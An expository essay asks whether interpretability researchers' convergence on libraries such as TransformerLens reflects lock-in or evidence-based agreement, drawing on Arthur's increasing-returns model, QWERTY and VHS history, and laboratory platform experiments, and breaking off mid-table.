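# Why Researchers Converge on One Interpretability Library: Lock-in or Agreement

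## Interpretability libraries and two explanations of a common standard

An interpretability library is software that lets a researcher read and change the internal values of a neural network while it runs. Most of its users work in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks and find out which internal parts do what. The best-known library is TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda created in 2022. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a review of the field, calls it "a key practical tool". *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) describes it as widely used, although the framework presented in that paper does not run on it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) studies AI agents that run interpretability experiments using tools built on TransformerLens.

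A field might settle on one library for convenience, because colleagues use it, courses teach it, and switching takes work. Or researchers might have looked at the evidence and judged the library and its methods correct. These cases look the same from outside, since researchers load the library with the same line of code in both. The library's popularity is some reason to trust results obtained with it if researchers chose it on evidence, but hardly any reason if they chose it for convenience.

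### What a library does

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then revises these lists. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next token from those with high scores.

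To read or change a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, researchers insert their own code between the steps of the computation. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern throughout research on the internals of trained networks. PyTorch, the general-purpose software in which most researchers write networks, already allows this through hooks. A hook is a function that a researcher attaches to a point in the network. When the computation reaches that point, the function receives the current activation and can save a copy or return a different one. A library mostly saves labour. In one example from the paper, forcing three neurons of a Llama model to a fixed value turns an answer such as "truth" into "lie". This intervention takes six lines in plain PyTorch and three with the paper's library. Researchers therefore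 don't strictly need a library for this work, which is one reason to take convenience seriously as an explanation.

The standard experiment is activation patching. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, work through a small case on the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of". It predicts "Rome".
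3. Run the Colosseum sentence again, but at layer 20 overwrite the activation at "um", the last of the four tokens that make up "Colosseum", with the saved activation from "Tower". Let the remaining layers carry on from there. The model now predicts "Paris".

The result is interpretable because the two sentences differ only in the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, contrast patching with ablation, in which the researcher overwrites an activation with zeros. This removes everything the activation carried, including that the sentence is in English, that it states a fact about a place, and that the place is the Colosseum. Patching from a well-chosen second sentence changes only one of these. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence would locate where the model represents language, and patching between "in the city of" and "in the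 country of" would locate the part that determines which fact about the landmark it recalls.

Several libraries make this experiment easy. TransformerLens lets the user save, edit, remove or replace any activation, and it now loads more than 9,000 open models. NNsight works directly on any PyTorch model. The user writes ordinary Python as if the model's internal values were already available, and can send the same experiment to shared servers that hold models too large for a laptop. With *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), the user describes an intervention in a configuration file rather than in code, so that others can load and rerun it. Dumas (2025) built *nnterp*, a thin layer on top of NNsight, because the same part of a network has different names in GPT-2 and Llama, and nnterp gives both the same name. SAELens is more specialised. It trains and loads sparse autoencoders, small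 networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few recognisable features. It integrates closely with TransformerLens but works with any PyTorch model.

TransformerLens is the most familiar of a small group of libraries, so the "common standard" is not a monopoly. Bayat Makou and colleagues, for example, built their framework on nnterp and NNsight and used SAELens for part of it.

### Four things a user may accept

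To say that researchers "accept" a library is vague, because a user can accept at least four separate things along with it.

The most basic is faithful access, meaning that the numbers a library returns as the activation at layer 20 should be the ones the original model computes there. For most of its history, TransformerLens ran its own rewritten version of each model, which Dumas names as a source of numerical mismatch. The mismatch can be small. TransformerLens' documentation page *Special Cases* reports that Mixtral, a model that routes each token to a few of several sub-networks, showed logit errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002 when run at reduced precision. The page adds that tiny errors can grow in such models, because a slight change may send a token to a different sub-network.

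Working on the original code avoids that mismatch, but changes to that code can break experiments. Most open models run on code from the company HuggingFace, and starting with version 4.54, some layers returned an activation directly instead of inside a package. A script written to take the first item of the package would then take the first slice of the activation without crashing. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. The automatic checks in nnterp caught it on the first day, though Dumas calls them sanity checks, not guarantees of correctness.

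A library also has defaults, the settings it uses when the user chooses nothing. Older versions of TransformerLens applied weight processing when loading a model unless the user switched it off. This rewrote the model's parameters to make its internal values easier to analyse without changing its predictions. Two people could therefore run the same model on the same sentence and record different activations without either making a mistake. Some analyses rely on the processed values, including direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each component adds to a token's score. Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the maintainers had reversed the default in April 2026, so the new way of loading a model leaves its parameters unchanged unless the user asks for the processing. Another default puts a start-of-text marker in front of every prompt, even for models not trained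 with one, according to the reference page for the *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*. There may be good reasons for both settings, but a user who never noticed them has adopted them without weighing those reasons.

Each library also lets users run some methods with a short call and leaves others for them to write. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) compares libraries on one type of analysis, which extracts activations, learns recurring concepts from them, labels the concepts and scores their importance. It lists TransformerLens, NNsight and nnterp as supporting only the extraction, and SAELens as supporting the learning but not the extraction.

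An easy method may still be a bad one. Wu and colleagues used pyvene to find where a model represents the gender of a name in sentences like "Sarah walked because she". They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the gender from an activation, and it scored 100% at almost every place they tried. They also trained an intervention, which swaps part of an activation between two sentences and checks whether the pronoun changes. The intervention identified far fewer places. The probe was detecting gender information that the model may not use for the task, and a user who ran only the probe would not have discovered this.

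*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) collects failures of this sort, in which a broken measurement returns a plausible number and no error message. In one case, a common method for estimating the contribution of an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) gave a result about three times too high because it left out a normalising step applied after each block of the network. The evidence shows that such failures happen in ordinary use, but it comes from a single research programme and four models, so it does not establish how common they are.

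Finally, even if the access is faithful, the defaults are sensible and patching is a sound method, researchers must still decide what the switch from "Rome" to "Paris" shows. Lincroft and colleagues conclude only that the model's answer depended on information at that one site, for that pair of sentences. The patch does not establish that the model stores the information only there, or that the same site matters for other landmarks.

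The direction of the patch matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two tests. Copying activations from a working run into a spoiled one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer. Copying spoiled activations into a working run tests whether they are necessary to keep it. They imagine a component C that needs correct input from both A and B. Repairing only one of them does nothing, because the other is still wrong, so the sufficiency test misses both. Spoiling either one breaks the answer, so the necessity test finds both. If C needs only one of the two, the results reverse, because repairing either one restores the answer and spoiling just one has no effect. A researcher who runs only one test and reports that a component does or doesn't matter can therefore be wrong even if the software works correctly.

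Bayat Makou and colleagues found a real case of this when they reran a well-known study of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary", and the original study had traced this to a few attention heads, called name movers. Patching gave a consistent result, with the three name movers having the strongest effects of all the heads in favour of the right name. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three with average values, the model's preference for the right name rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520, so this test does not support the claim that the heads are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that take over when a name mover fails, which could explain the result. By their account, though, backups usually make up only part of the loss, so some drop should remain.

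People sometimes agree at one of these levels and disagree at another. The library *reward-lens* (2026) is for reward models, which score an answer instead of predicting the next word. Its developers chose not to build on TransformerLens because its high-level tools assume an output over a vocabulary, but they kept the methods, including patching. Conversely, someone could use TransformerLens every day to read activations and still think little of half the papers written with it. A count of papers that use a library is at best evidence that researchers found the access it provides good enough to work with, and it is very little evidence of agreement at the other three levels.

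### Convenience and epistemic agreement

Economists have terms for the first explanation, convenience. A tool has increasing returns to adoption if it becomes more worth using as more people use it. If the gain comes from compatibility with other users, it is called a network effect. A doctoral student who uses the same library as the rest of the laboratory can run the others' notebooks and paste in their fixes. If everyone else moved to another library, the student would lose that benefit even though the software had not changed.

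A switching cost is what a user loses in time, code and skill by moving to another tool. Even someone who works alone faces it. A researcher who moves to NNsight after two years of writing scripts with TransformerLens's names for the parts of a network has to rewrite those scripts and relearn which mistakes to watch for. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) covers network effects and switching costs in separate short essays. The distinction matters because a good conversion program would reduce the switching cost but wouldn't get a researcher's colleagues to switch.

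Either switching costs or network effects can hold people to an early choice. Farrell and Klemperer argue in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that both hinder customers from changing supplier, even when another supplier becomes more efficient. They are writing about firms, which can charge captive customers more. Interpretability libraries are free, so the point about pricing doesn't apply, but users can be locked in to a free library too.

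Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events and not only on present conditions. Puffert, in the encyclopedia entry *path dependence*, summarizes the idea as "history matters". If two libraries would have served equally well and one became standard because it appeared a year earlier, comparing their present features will not explain the result. The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled how small early leads can decide such contests. Once a standard exists, lock-in can keep it in place. Lock-in is a state in which no single user gains by leaving the common tool, even if all might gain by leaving together. Neither path dependence nor lock-in implies that the standard is bad, since the library that came first may also be the best one.

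The rival explanation is epistemic agreement, in which researchers converge on a method because each of them has judged, on evidence, that it is correct. If one person compares a library's output with the original model and a thousand others take that person's word for it, this is not epistemic agreement, because only one person has checked the library.

Both explanations can hold at once, even for one person. A student may start with TransformerLens because the course used it, later compare its activations with the original model's, and stay because they match. Each process also reinforces the other. A library that returned plainly wrong numbers would probably have lost its first users before any network effect could build up, and a library with many users has more people who might find its bugs. How much each process contributes may differ between the levels of acceptance. Few people choose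 a default, so convenience may account for nearly all of the uniformity in defaults. Researchers have published critiques of activation patching and argue over when it misleads, so some of the agreement about it could rest on that scrutiny.

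## How increasing returns bring a community to one tool

A tool can become universal even when half of its users would have preferred another one. W. Brian Arthur explained how this happens in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). According to his website, *W. Brian Arthur*, four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before it appeared as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Scott Page, who introduced a reprint in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, counts more than 13,000 citations.

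Alfred Marshall had already noticed in the 1890s that if several firms each become more efficient as they grow, one of them will take the whole market. He could say only that the winner would be the one with a good start. Arthur treated the start as a series of random events and calculated where they lead.

### Two tools and two types of adopter

Two tools, A and B, do the same job. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each picks a tool and keeps it. Half of them are of type R and would choose A if neither tool had any users. The other half are of type S and would choose B. The R types might be researchers who want every model laid out in the same way, and the S types researchers who need to reach models too large for a laptop. They arrive in random order, so the next person is equally likely to be either type. Everyone knows exactly what each tool is worth to them at the moment they choose:

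| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| Type S | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already adopted each tool. The natural payoffs a_R and b_R are what an R type would get from each tool if it had no other users. Each earlier adopter of a tool adds r to its payoff for an R type and s to its payoff for an S type. Under increasing returns, r and s are both positive.

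An R type gives up A when B pays more, which happens when b_R + r·n_B is greater than a_R + r·n_A. Rearranging gives

n_A − n_B < −(a_R − b_R)/r.

An S type gives up B when

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s.

Only A's lead over B matters, not the total number of users. Each threshold is the strength of a type's natural preference divided by the value of one more user.

While the lead stays between the thresholds, each R type who arrives raises it by one and each S type lowers it by one. The lead therefore follows a random walk, like a running tally of coin tosses. Past either threshold, both types choose the same tool, so its lead grows with every arrival. This makes the thresholds absorbing barriers, and a random walk between two such barriers eventually reaches one of them with probability 1.

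Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. If a tool ran on a shared server that slowed down as people joined, r and s would be negative, and newcomers would avoid whichever tool was too far ahead. The barriers would push the lead back toward zero, and each tool would end up with half of the users.

### A worked example

Suppose each researcher gets a benefit of 10 from the tool they naturally prefer and 8 from the other, and each earlier adopter of a tool adds 0.2 to its benefit. A lead of 10 users then exactly offsets a preference for the other tool, because 10 × 0.2 = 2. If people follow their natural preference when the benefits are equal, lock-in comes at a lead of 11. For example, if A has 40 users and B has 29, a new S type, who prefers B, would get 8 + 8 = 16 from A and 10 + 5.8 = 15.8 from B. They therefore choose A, and so does everyone after them.

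For a fair random walk, the average number of steps before it hits a barrier is the product of the distances to the two barriers, which here is 11 × 11, or 121 adoptions. The set-up treats the tools alike, so each wins half the time. Settling ties by chance, as the online appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* does, would lower the average only to about 108. The value each extra user adds matters more. Puffert uses the same natural payoffs but lets each adopter add only 0.1, which puts the barriers at a lead of 21 and the average time to lock-in at 441 adoptions.

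The same researchers, with the same preferences, can end up unanimous or evenly split depending on the order in which they arrive. In a group of 22 researchers, 11 of each type, if the R types all come first, A has 11 users and B has none when the first S type arrives, and all 22 end up on A. If the S types all come first, all 22 end up on B. If the two types alternate, each tool gets 11 users.

The outcome still depends on what people want. If 55% of arrivals are R types instead of half, the walk drifts toward A, and A wins about 90% of the time. A's win is therefore some evidence that more people preferred it. But A's share of new users goes to 100% even though only 55% of them naturally prefer it, so the share of people using a tool greatly overstates the share who liked it better to begin with.

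### When one tool is better

Now suppose B is better by 1 for everyone, and everyone knows it. Before counting other users, the R types get 10 from A and 9 from B, and the S types get 8 from A and 11 from B. The R types still prefer A, but only by 1, so they switch to B once it leads by more than 5 users. The S types prefer B by 3, so they switch to A only once it leads by more than 15. The barriers move to +16 and −6.

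A fair random walk that starts at zero reaches the upper barrier first with a probability equal to the distance to the lower barrier divided by the distance between the two. That gives A a chance of 6/22, or about 27%. Arthur's general formula ignores the fact that adopters come in whole numbers. Once corrected, it reads

s(a_R − b_R) / [s(a_R − b_R) + r(b_S − a_S)],

which gives 25%. (The appendix prints the two tools' chances the wrong way round, and the formula in the working paper has a similar slip.)

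So the worse tool, A, wins more than a quarter of the time, even though nobody is mistaken about anything. A is worse on average, but not for everyone. If it wins, each R type is 1 better off than in an equally large community on B, and each S type is 3 worse off, for an average loss of 1 per person.

The strength of increasing returns has little effect on the chance of this error. If each adopter adds 0.1 instead of 0.2, the barriers move out to +31 and −11, so the community takes longer to settle on one tool, but A's chance is 11/42, about 26%, almost the same as before. The size of B's advantage relative to the differences in taste matters more. If B were better by more than 2, even the R types would choose it from the start, and A would never get a single user. In this model, then, a somewhat worse tool can win, but a much worse one can't as long as people can see the difference. An interpretability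 library that returned obviously wrong activations, for example, would get no users.

### Four properties of the outcome

Arthur defines four properties that an outcome may have, and shows that increasing returns can take away all of them.

An outcome is predictable if an observer can forecast each tool's share of users more and more accurately as the number of adoptions grows. Arthur's observer knows everyone's payoffs but not the order in which they arrive. Arthur attributes that order to "small events", which are too fine-grained for the observer's model to include. With constant returns, where r and s are zero, the observer can still forecast the shares well. After 10,000 arrivals the typical lead is about 100, so A's share is usually within a percentage point of one half. With increasing returns, the observer can predict that one tool will win but not which one.

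A closely related property is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if different runs of small events lead to the same result in the long run because the accidents average out. This fails in the example of the 22 researchers because early accidents push the lead past a barrier and later ones cannot bring it back. Both failures need random arrivals as well as increasing returns. If everyone were of one type, the first person would take the tool with the higher natural payoff, everyone else would follow, and the observer could predict it all.

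Increasing returns alone make an outcome inflexible. Arthur calls an outcome flexible if a small change in one tool's payoff, made at any time, can still affect later choices. In the first example, when A has just reached a lead of 11, an S type gains only 0.2 by choosing A over B, so a small improvement to B would win that person back. When A leads by 50, the improvement has to be worth more than 8 to attract S types and more than 12 to attract R types. By then, a small subsidy to the losing tool does nothing, and a large enough one drives out the dominant tool instead of restoring a balance. Arthur advises anyone who favors an outcome to tilt the process at the start. A tutorial written in a library's first months could matter more than a much better one written years later.

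Inefficiency doesn't require chance either. Arthur calls an outcome efficient if people never pass over an option that would have benefited them more than the one they took. Puffert reproduces a case from the 1989 article in which everybody has the same preferences. Tool A's benefit to each new user starts at 10 and rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. The first person chooses A, which makes it more attractive to the second, and so on. After 90 adoptions A's benefit is 19, but B's would have been 31 after as many. Any community of more than 61 people would have got a higher total benefit from B. This happens because each person compares the tools' current benefits and ignores how their own choice affects later users. Economists have long disputed whether people with foresight, or a company that owned B, would let this happen, with the QWERTY keyboard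 as their main example.

These results depend on Arthur's stated simplifying assumptions that nobody can delay choosing until a winner is clear, nobody owns the tools or sets a price for them, and returns depend only on past adoptions. The results also hold for more than two tools and for unequal numbers of R and S types. If everyone's preferences differ a little, the hard barriers become a gradual slope, and market exclusion then needs further conditions.

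Two changes matter more for a research field. The first is to make the pool of adopters finite. Arthur's is infinite, but a finite pool may run out before the walk reaches a barrier. With the payoffs of the first example and only 100 researchers, about 46% of the time neither tool has locked in. The second is to let returns level off. Suppose a tool gains nothing from users beyond its fortieth. If both tools reach 40 users before either leads by 11, researchers again choose by their natural preferences, and the two tools can coexist for good. This seems a plausible reason why interpretability has a few libraries in common use and not just one, since a library's first few dozen users probably do much more for a newcomer than the thousandth does.

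### Network effects and improvement through use

Earlier adopters make a tool more attractive for two main reasons, which Arthur's r and s don't distinguish. Which reason applies affects what we can infer from the tool's popularity.

Network effects are one source of increasing returns. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, describe three ways they arise. A telephone is more useful when more people have one. A computer is more useful when many people own the same kind, because developers write more software for it. A common make of car is easier to repair, because more mechanics know it. An interpretability library can benefit in all three ways: colleagues can run the same notebook, outsiders write tutorials and add-ons for it, and more people recognise its error messages. In *Systems Competition and Network Effects* (1994), Katz and Shapiro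 extend the idea to markets in which people combine compatible components, as researchers do when they use a library with a model, a trained sparse autoencoder and someone else's plotting code.

The size of a product's network depends on which other products it works with. Owners of different brands of stereo could play the same records, so they all belonged to one network. Four-channel players used several incompatible technologies, each with its own records and therefore its own network. A notebook written for one interpretability library usually won't run in another, so for notebooks each library has its own network. SAELens, by contrast, works with any PyTorch model, so a researcher can adopt it without leaving another library's network. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, while firms with small networks tend to favor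 it because it gives their customers access to the other firms' networks.

Their model also includes expectations, which Arthur's leaves out. Buyers have to choose before they know how many users each network will have, so each buyer values a product at some personal amount plus a bonus that depends on how many users they expect. The bonus grows with the network, but each additional user adds less to it, and eventually almost nothing. Katz and Shapiro look for outcomes in which the expectations come true. If all the products are compatible, there is only one such outcome, and the firms share the market equally. If they aren't, there can be several, including some in which a single firm makes all the sales because buyers expected it to dominate and were willing to pay more for its product.

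The analysis of prices doesn't apply to free libraries, but the part about expectations does. A doctoral student who thinks the field will be using A in three years has a reason to learn A now, even if B has more users today. If enough students expect this, their choices will make it true, whatever led them to expect it. Arthur made a similar point about competing standards in 1983, and his 1989 article adds that rational expectations about later adopters can make lock-in worse.

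The other source of increasing returns is improvement through use. Cowan and Foray (1995), in *The Changing Economics of Technological Learning*, point out that a new technology is usually primitive, and that people learn much of what they know about it by using it. Their example is a software company that changes its program when customers find bugs. The better program attracts more users, who find more bugs.

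Improvement through use would survive if all the other users of a library vanished overnight, because the bugs they had found would stay fixed. The network effect would disappear, because there would be nobody left to swap notebooks with. Arthur's assumptions fit improvement through use better. In his model, each person gets the version available on the day they choose and gains nothing from later adopters. With a network effect, early users gain from later ones too.

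A library that is popular because of network effects may be no better than a rival that nobody uses. If it is popular because use has improved it, it may well be better by now, but partly because it was popular. Comparing two libraries today can't show whether the better one won on merit or became good after winning by luck.

Arthur makes this point about cars. Gasoline engines gained a decisive lead over steam between 1896 and 1898, when one or two gasoline designs were better than the steam engines of the time. Manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to gasoline engines, which were then developed for decades. Arthur cites engineering studies from the 1970s suggesting that steam might have done as well or better with the same attention, though he advises caution about such claims. That gasoline engines were better in 1950 is poor evidence that they were the better choice in 1896.

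### Tools of unknown merit

In Arthur's model, adopters know what each tool is worth to them. In practice, people usually have to use a new tool to find out. An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Everyone knows that tool A works on 60% of tasks. Tool B works on 80% if it is good and 40% if it is bad, and people think there is a 55% chance that it is good. Its expected success rate is therefore 62%, so the first user tries B.

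If the trial fails, the chance that B is good drops to 29% and B's expected success rate drops to 52%, so the next user takes A. People using A learn nothing about B, so the estimate stays at 52% and nobody tries B again. One success followed by one failure also ends the trials, because it leaves B's expected success rate at 58%. If B is the good tool, the trials still end in one of these two ways 36% of the time.

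Everyone in this example reasons correctly from all the available evidence. The community still abandons the better tool, because each user wants the best result on their own task, and trying that tool again would mostly benefit later users.

Robin Cowan's doctoral thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, models a central authority that chooses one technology in each period and tries to get the most value from the whole sequence of choices. The technologies improve as they are used, and the authority may use one that looks worse now in order to learn about it. Cowan shows that the authority does better on average than a free market. Even so, one technology eventually takes over completely, and the authority can't guarantee that it is the better one.

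The authority can be sure that it has finished with a technology only if technologies improve with use. Every period spent on A then also makes A better, until B's possible advantage no longer justifies developing B from its primitive state. From that point on, the authority knows that it will use only A, though it may have tried B only a few times.

Cowan's simulations suggest that stronger learning brings lock-in sooner and makes the worse technology more likely to win. In the example from Arthur's model, where everyone knew the tools' merits from the start, the strength of increasing returns had almost no effect on those odds. When people still have to discover the tools' merits, an early lock-in stops them before they have finished.

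Cowan's historical case is nuclear power. According to Cowan and Foray, engineers at a conference in Geneva in 1955 discussed about 100 types of reactor, and three years later only about 12 were left. When the US Navy decided to build a nuclear submarine, the Atomic Energy Commission's initial experiments covered six types, but only two remained under consideration. After one experience with each, intensive development over the next decade went to just one. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), Cowan argues that early adoption and heavy development largely explain why light water reactors came to dominate the market, although he describes them as inferior to other designs. That judgement is hard to confirm, partly because designs that lost early never built up a comparable operating record, so the case for them rests more on projections.

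Standardizing later would also have had drawbacks. Cowan and Foray note that while several versions compete, some users invest in one that will disappear. Once most people use the same version, its faults are easier to notice, because many users run into the same anomaly and can compare what they saw. A shared interpretability library has this advantage over ten private ones.

How far Cowan's mechanism applies to such a library depends on what people need to find out about it. Anyone can test whether the library gives faithful access to a model by running the same sentence through the library and the original model and comparing the numbers. A library can pass that test on its first day, before it has a community of users. It is much harder to predict which analyses it would make practical after three years of bug reports and add-ons, and a library that few people adopt will never get that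 much development.

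## Whether a community stays with a worse tool

A tool that has already won can keep its users even if a rival is better, but only up to a point. *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) gives the condition for a simple case. Each user gets a standard's own quality, q, plus a network benefit that grows with the share of people who use it and reaches λ when everyone does. If everyone uses standard i, each person gets q_i + λ. Someone who leaves alone for the best standard gets only its quality, q*. Nobody gains by leaving as long as

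q_i + λ > q*.

For example, users stay with a standard of quality 8 over one of quality 10 if the network benefit is 3, because each gets 11 by staying and 10 by leaving alone. All of them would get 13 if they moved together. If the network benefit is 1, staying gives only 9, so they leave. A switching cost protects the worse standard further, because it is subtracted from the 10 a user gets by leaving alone.

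In theory, then, a community can keep using a worse tool. Economists have argued for forty years about whether this happens in practice, mostly using the typewriter keyboard as their example.

### David's argument about QWERTY

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the QWERTY keyboard layout to a mechanical fault. Christopher Latham Sholes applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. His machine printed with typebars, metal arms that each carried a letter, and they jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys from their original alphabetical order to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took on the machine in 1873, and Remington's mechanics finished the layout.

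The United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Some rival machines had no typebars and so didn't need QWERTY. They used a layout called the Ideal, whose home row, DHIATENSOR, had enough letters to write over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

David attributes this to three conditions that arose with touch typing in the late 1880s. First, machines and typists depended on each other, because a machine was more useful to an office that could hire typists who knew its layout, and a layout was more worth learning if many offices used it. Second, this produced increasing returns, because each new QWERTY machine or typist made QWERTY cheaper for everyone else to use. Third, the investment in training was hard to reverse, because typists couldn't easily unlearn a layout.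 Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists. Users of a research library make a similar investment in their scripts and habits.

David concluded that competition had pushed the industry too early into "standardization on the wrong system". His evidence was the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s. Its users held most of the speed records. The gain in efficiency repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days in US Navy experiments in the 1940s. An ordinary employer still had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another firm.

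### Three degrees of path dependence

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three claims that people make when they call an outcome path dependent. They illustrate them with VHS and Beta, two video cassette formats that competed in the 1970s and 1980s:

- First-degree path dependence is harmless. On this version of the story, the formats were equally good and an early accident decided between them.
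- Second-degree path dependence is regrettable, but nobody could have foreseen it. Beta turned out to be better, but nobody could have known this when buyers chose VHS.
- Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error. People knew enough to see that Beta was better, or they can see it now, and some feasible arrangement would get them the better format, but they stay with VHS.

Only avoidable error conflicts with the standard economic view that people who pursue their own interests reach efficient outcomes. Liebowitz and Margolis think such error is rare, because anyone who sees it can usually profit by correcting it. They adapt Arthur's example, in which tool A starts out better but tool B would be better with many users, by replacing the tools with towns and the users with firms. If 100 firms come, they gain a total of 1,450 in town A or 1,750 in town B. (Liebowitz and Margolis print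 2,090 for B, which includes an eleventh group of ten firms.) Someone who owns the land in B can pay the first firms to come and recover the money in rent from later ones, and the owner of A can't afford to match the offer. Patents and copyrights let the owner of a technology do the same.

The real history of video recorders supports them. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS cassettes were larger and held more tape. The VHS machines that RCA began selling in 1977 recorded for four hours, twice as long as Sony's. VHS outsold Beta within months, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. This is only one case, and a favorable one, since customers could easily see the difference and most of them did not yet own a recorder.

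The argument about ownership is weaker for a free library. If its developers paid people to adopt it, they couldn't recover the money by charging later users. A funder or an AI company might still pay for tutorials and maintenance because it wants the research done, but it would probably gain less from a better choice than a landowner would.

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replied that the three degrees sort outcomes by efficiency, whereas path dependence is a property of the process that leads to them. By lock-in he means that a system has entered a state it can't leave without an outside shock, and that state may be the best one available. He also thinks third-degree path dependence sets an unreasonable test. If everyone knew they would gain by moving, even after all the effort and expense of organizing the move, they would already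 have moved, so errors defined this way are bound to be rare.

This objection is only partly fair. Liebowitz and Margolis also count errors that people could have avoided earlier, even if correcting them now would cost too much. David is most interested in these cases. He points out that people spend a great deal working around old decisions, as programmers did before the year 2000, and call it progress. If a better choice at the start would have avoided the expense, part of it is a cost of path dependence, even if each repair was worth making. By the same reasoning, a field could have a good library today and still have spent more than it needed to get it.

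David recommends keeping options open until people know more about them, rather than having governments pick winners. He also suggests that scholars can get locked in, because economists who had spent years mastering models without history had trouble seeing what those models left out. If he is right, the difficulty of switching can affect what researchers believe about a method as well as which tool they use, but he uses this idea to explain his opponents' views and doesn't test it.

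### Whether QWERTY was a mistake

Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that QWERTY was an efficient design. The typebars on Sholes's machine hung in a ring, and neighboring ones tended to jam. They say Sholes made sure that letters next to each other in the ring rarely occur together in English. In their test, typing out Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words, would mean striking neighboring typebars in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with the Dvorak layout on the same machine.

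This is good evidence that the layout suited the machine, but it doesn't refute David's argument. David also said that Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce jams, but he objected that the industry standardized on QWERTY just as new machines were removing the reason for it. The evidence about the inventors' intentions is weaker. Galbraith and Kay examined about 600 letters and other documents and found only a few minor remarks about the keyboard layout. They attribute this to Sholes and his partner protecting a trade secret, but the letters would look much the same if the two men had thought the layout unimportant.

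Galbraith and Kay note that Dvorak himself conducted the Navy's 1944 study of his keyboard. In 1956 Earl Strong tested 20 typists for the US government and found no good reason to switch to the Dvorak layout. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak's supporters answer that Liebowitz and Margolis left out relevant facts about Strong. Galbraith and Kay also cite a model of finger movement in which Dvorak is slightly better, though QWERTY is better at alternating between the hands. The difference between the layouts is probably small, so QWERTY is a poor example of a community staying with a much worse tool.

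Galbraith and Kay add that QWERTY still dominates even though people can now remap a computer keyboard with free software. Remapping removes the cost of new hardware, but a QWERTY typist still has to learn the other layout, so we can't tell whether people stay because QWERTY is good or because relearning is a nuisance. The same problem arises when users of an interpretability library ignore a free rival.

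### Laboratory tests

In an experiment, the researchers decide which tool is worse, so that isn't in dispute. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, had groups of four people choose repeatedly between two platforms. Each group had two people of each of two types, like buyers and sellers, who earned more when people of the other type chose the same platform. All four earned more if they all chose one platform than if they all chose the other. But a group could also stay on the worse platform, because anyone who switched alone would earn less.

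HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, reports that 80 people took part and that each market lasted 15 periods. Only one platform, usually the worse one, was available for the first five periods. In all 60 markets the group ended up on a single platform, never the worse one. When the better platform came second and cost more to join, it still received 90% of choices after four periods. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) responded that the theory "probably should be laid to rest".

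Bozzo (2009) objected in a blog post that the experiment doesn't test Arthur's model or David's argument. Bozzo is right that the payoffs depend on who is on a platform in the current period, not on how many people have ever adopted it, and that people with different preferences don't arrive in random order. But Bozzo goes too far in treating the better platform as the only equilibrium, because the groups could in theory have settled on the worse one.

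The experiment also leaves out David's third condition. Once both platforms were open, participants could switch after any period with nothing to relearn, and they knew the payoffs in advance. The experiment therefore shows that network effects and a head start weren't enough to keep small groups on a platform they knew was worse.

Even this result depends on the exact payoffs, as Heggedal and Helland (2014) found in *Platform Selection in the Lab*. They first repeated the experiment with 48 students and Hossain and Morgan's own program, and got nearly the same result. They then ran it with 60 other students and changed one payoff. In one version of the game, each person earned 9 points per period if all four were on the better platform and 7 if all four were on the worse one. A person who was on the worse platform with both people of the other type, but without the other person of their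 own type, originally earned 8. Heggedal and Helland raised this to 19.

That situation shouldn't last, because the fourth person, alone on the better platform with 1 point, would get 7 by joining the others. In standard theory the change makes no difference to where a group settles. But it made a large difference to the share of choices that went to the better platform. In the last of the three markets that each student played, the averages were:

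| Platform with the head start | Original payoffs | One payoff raised |
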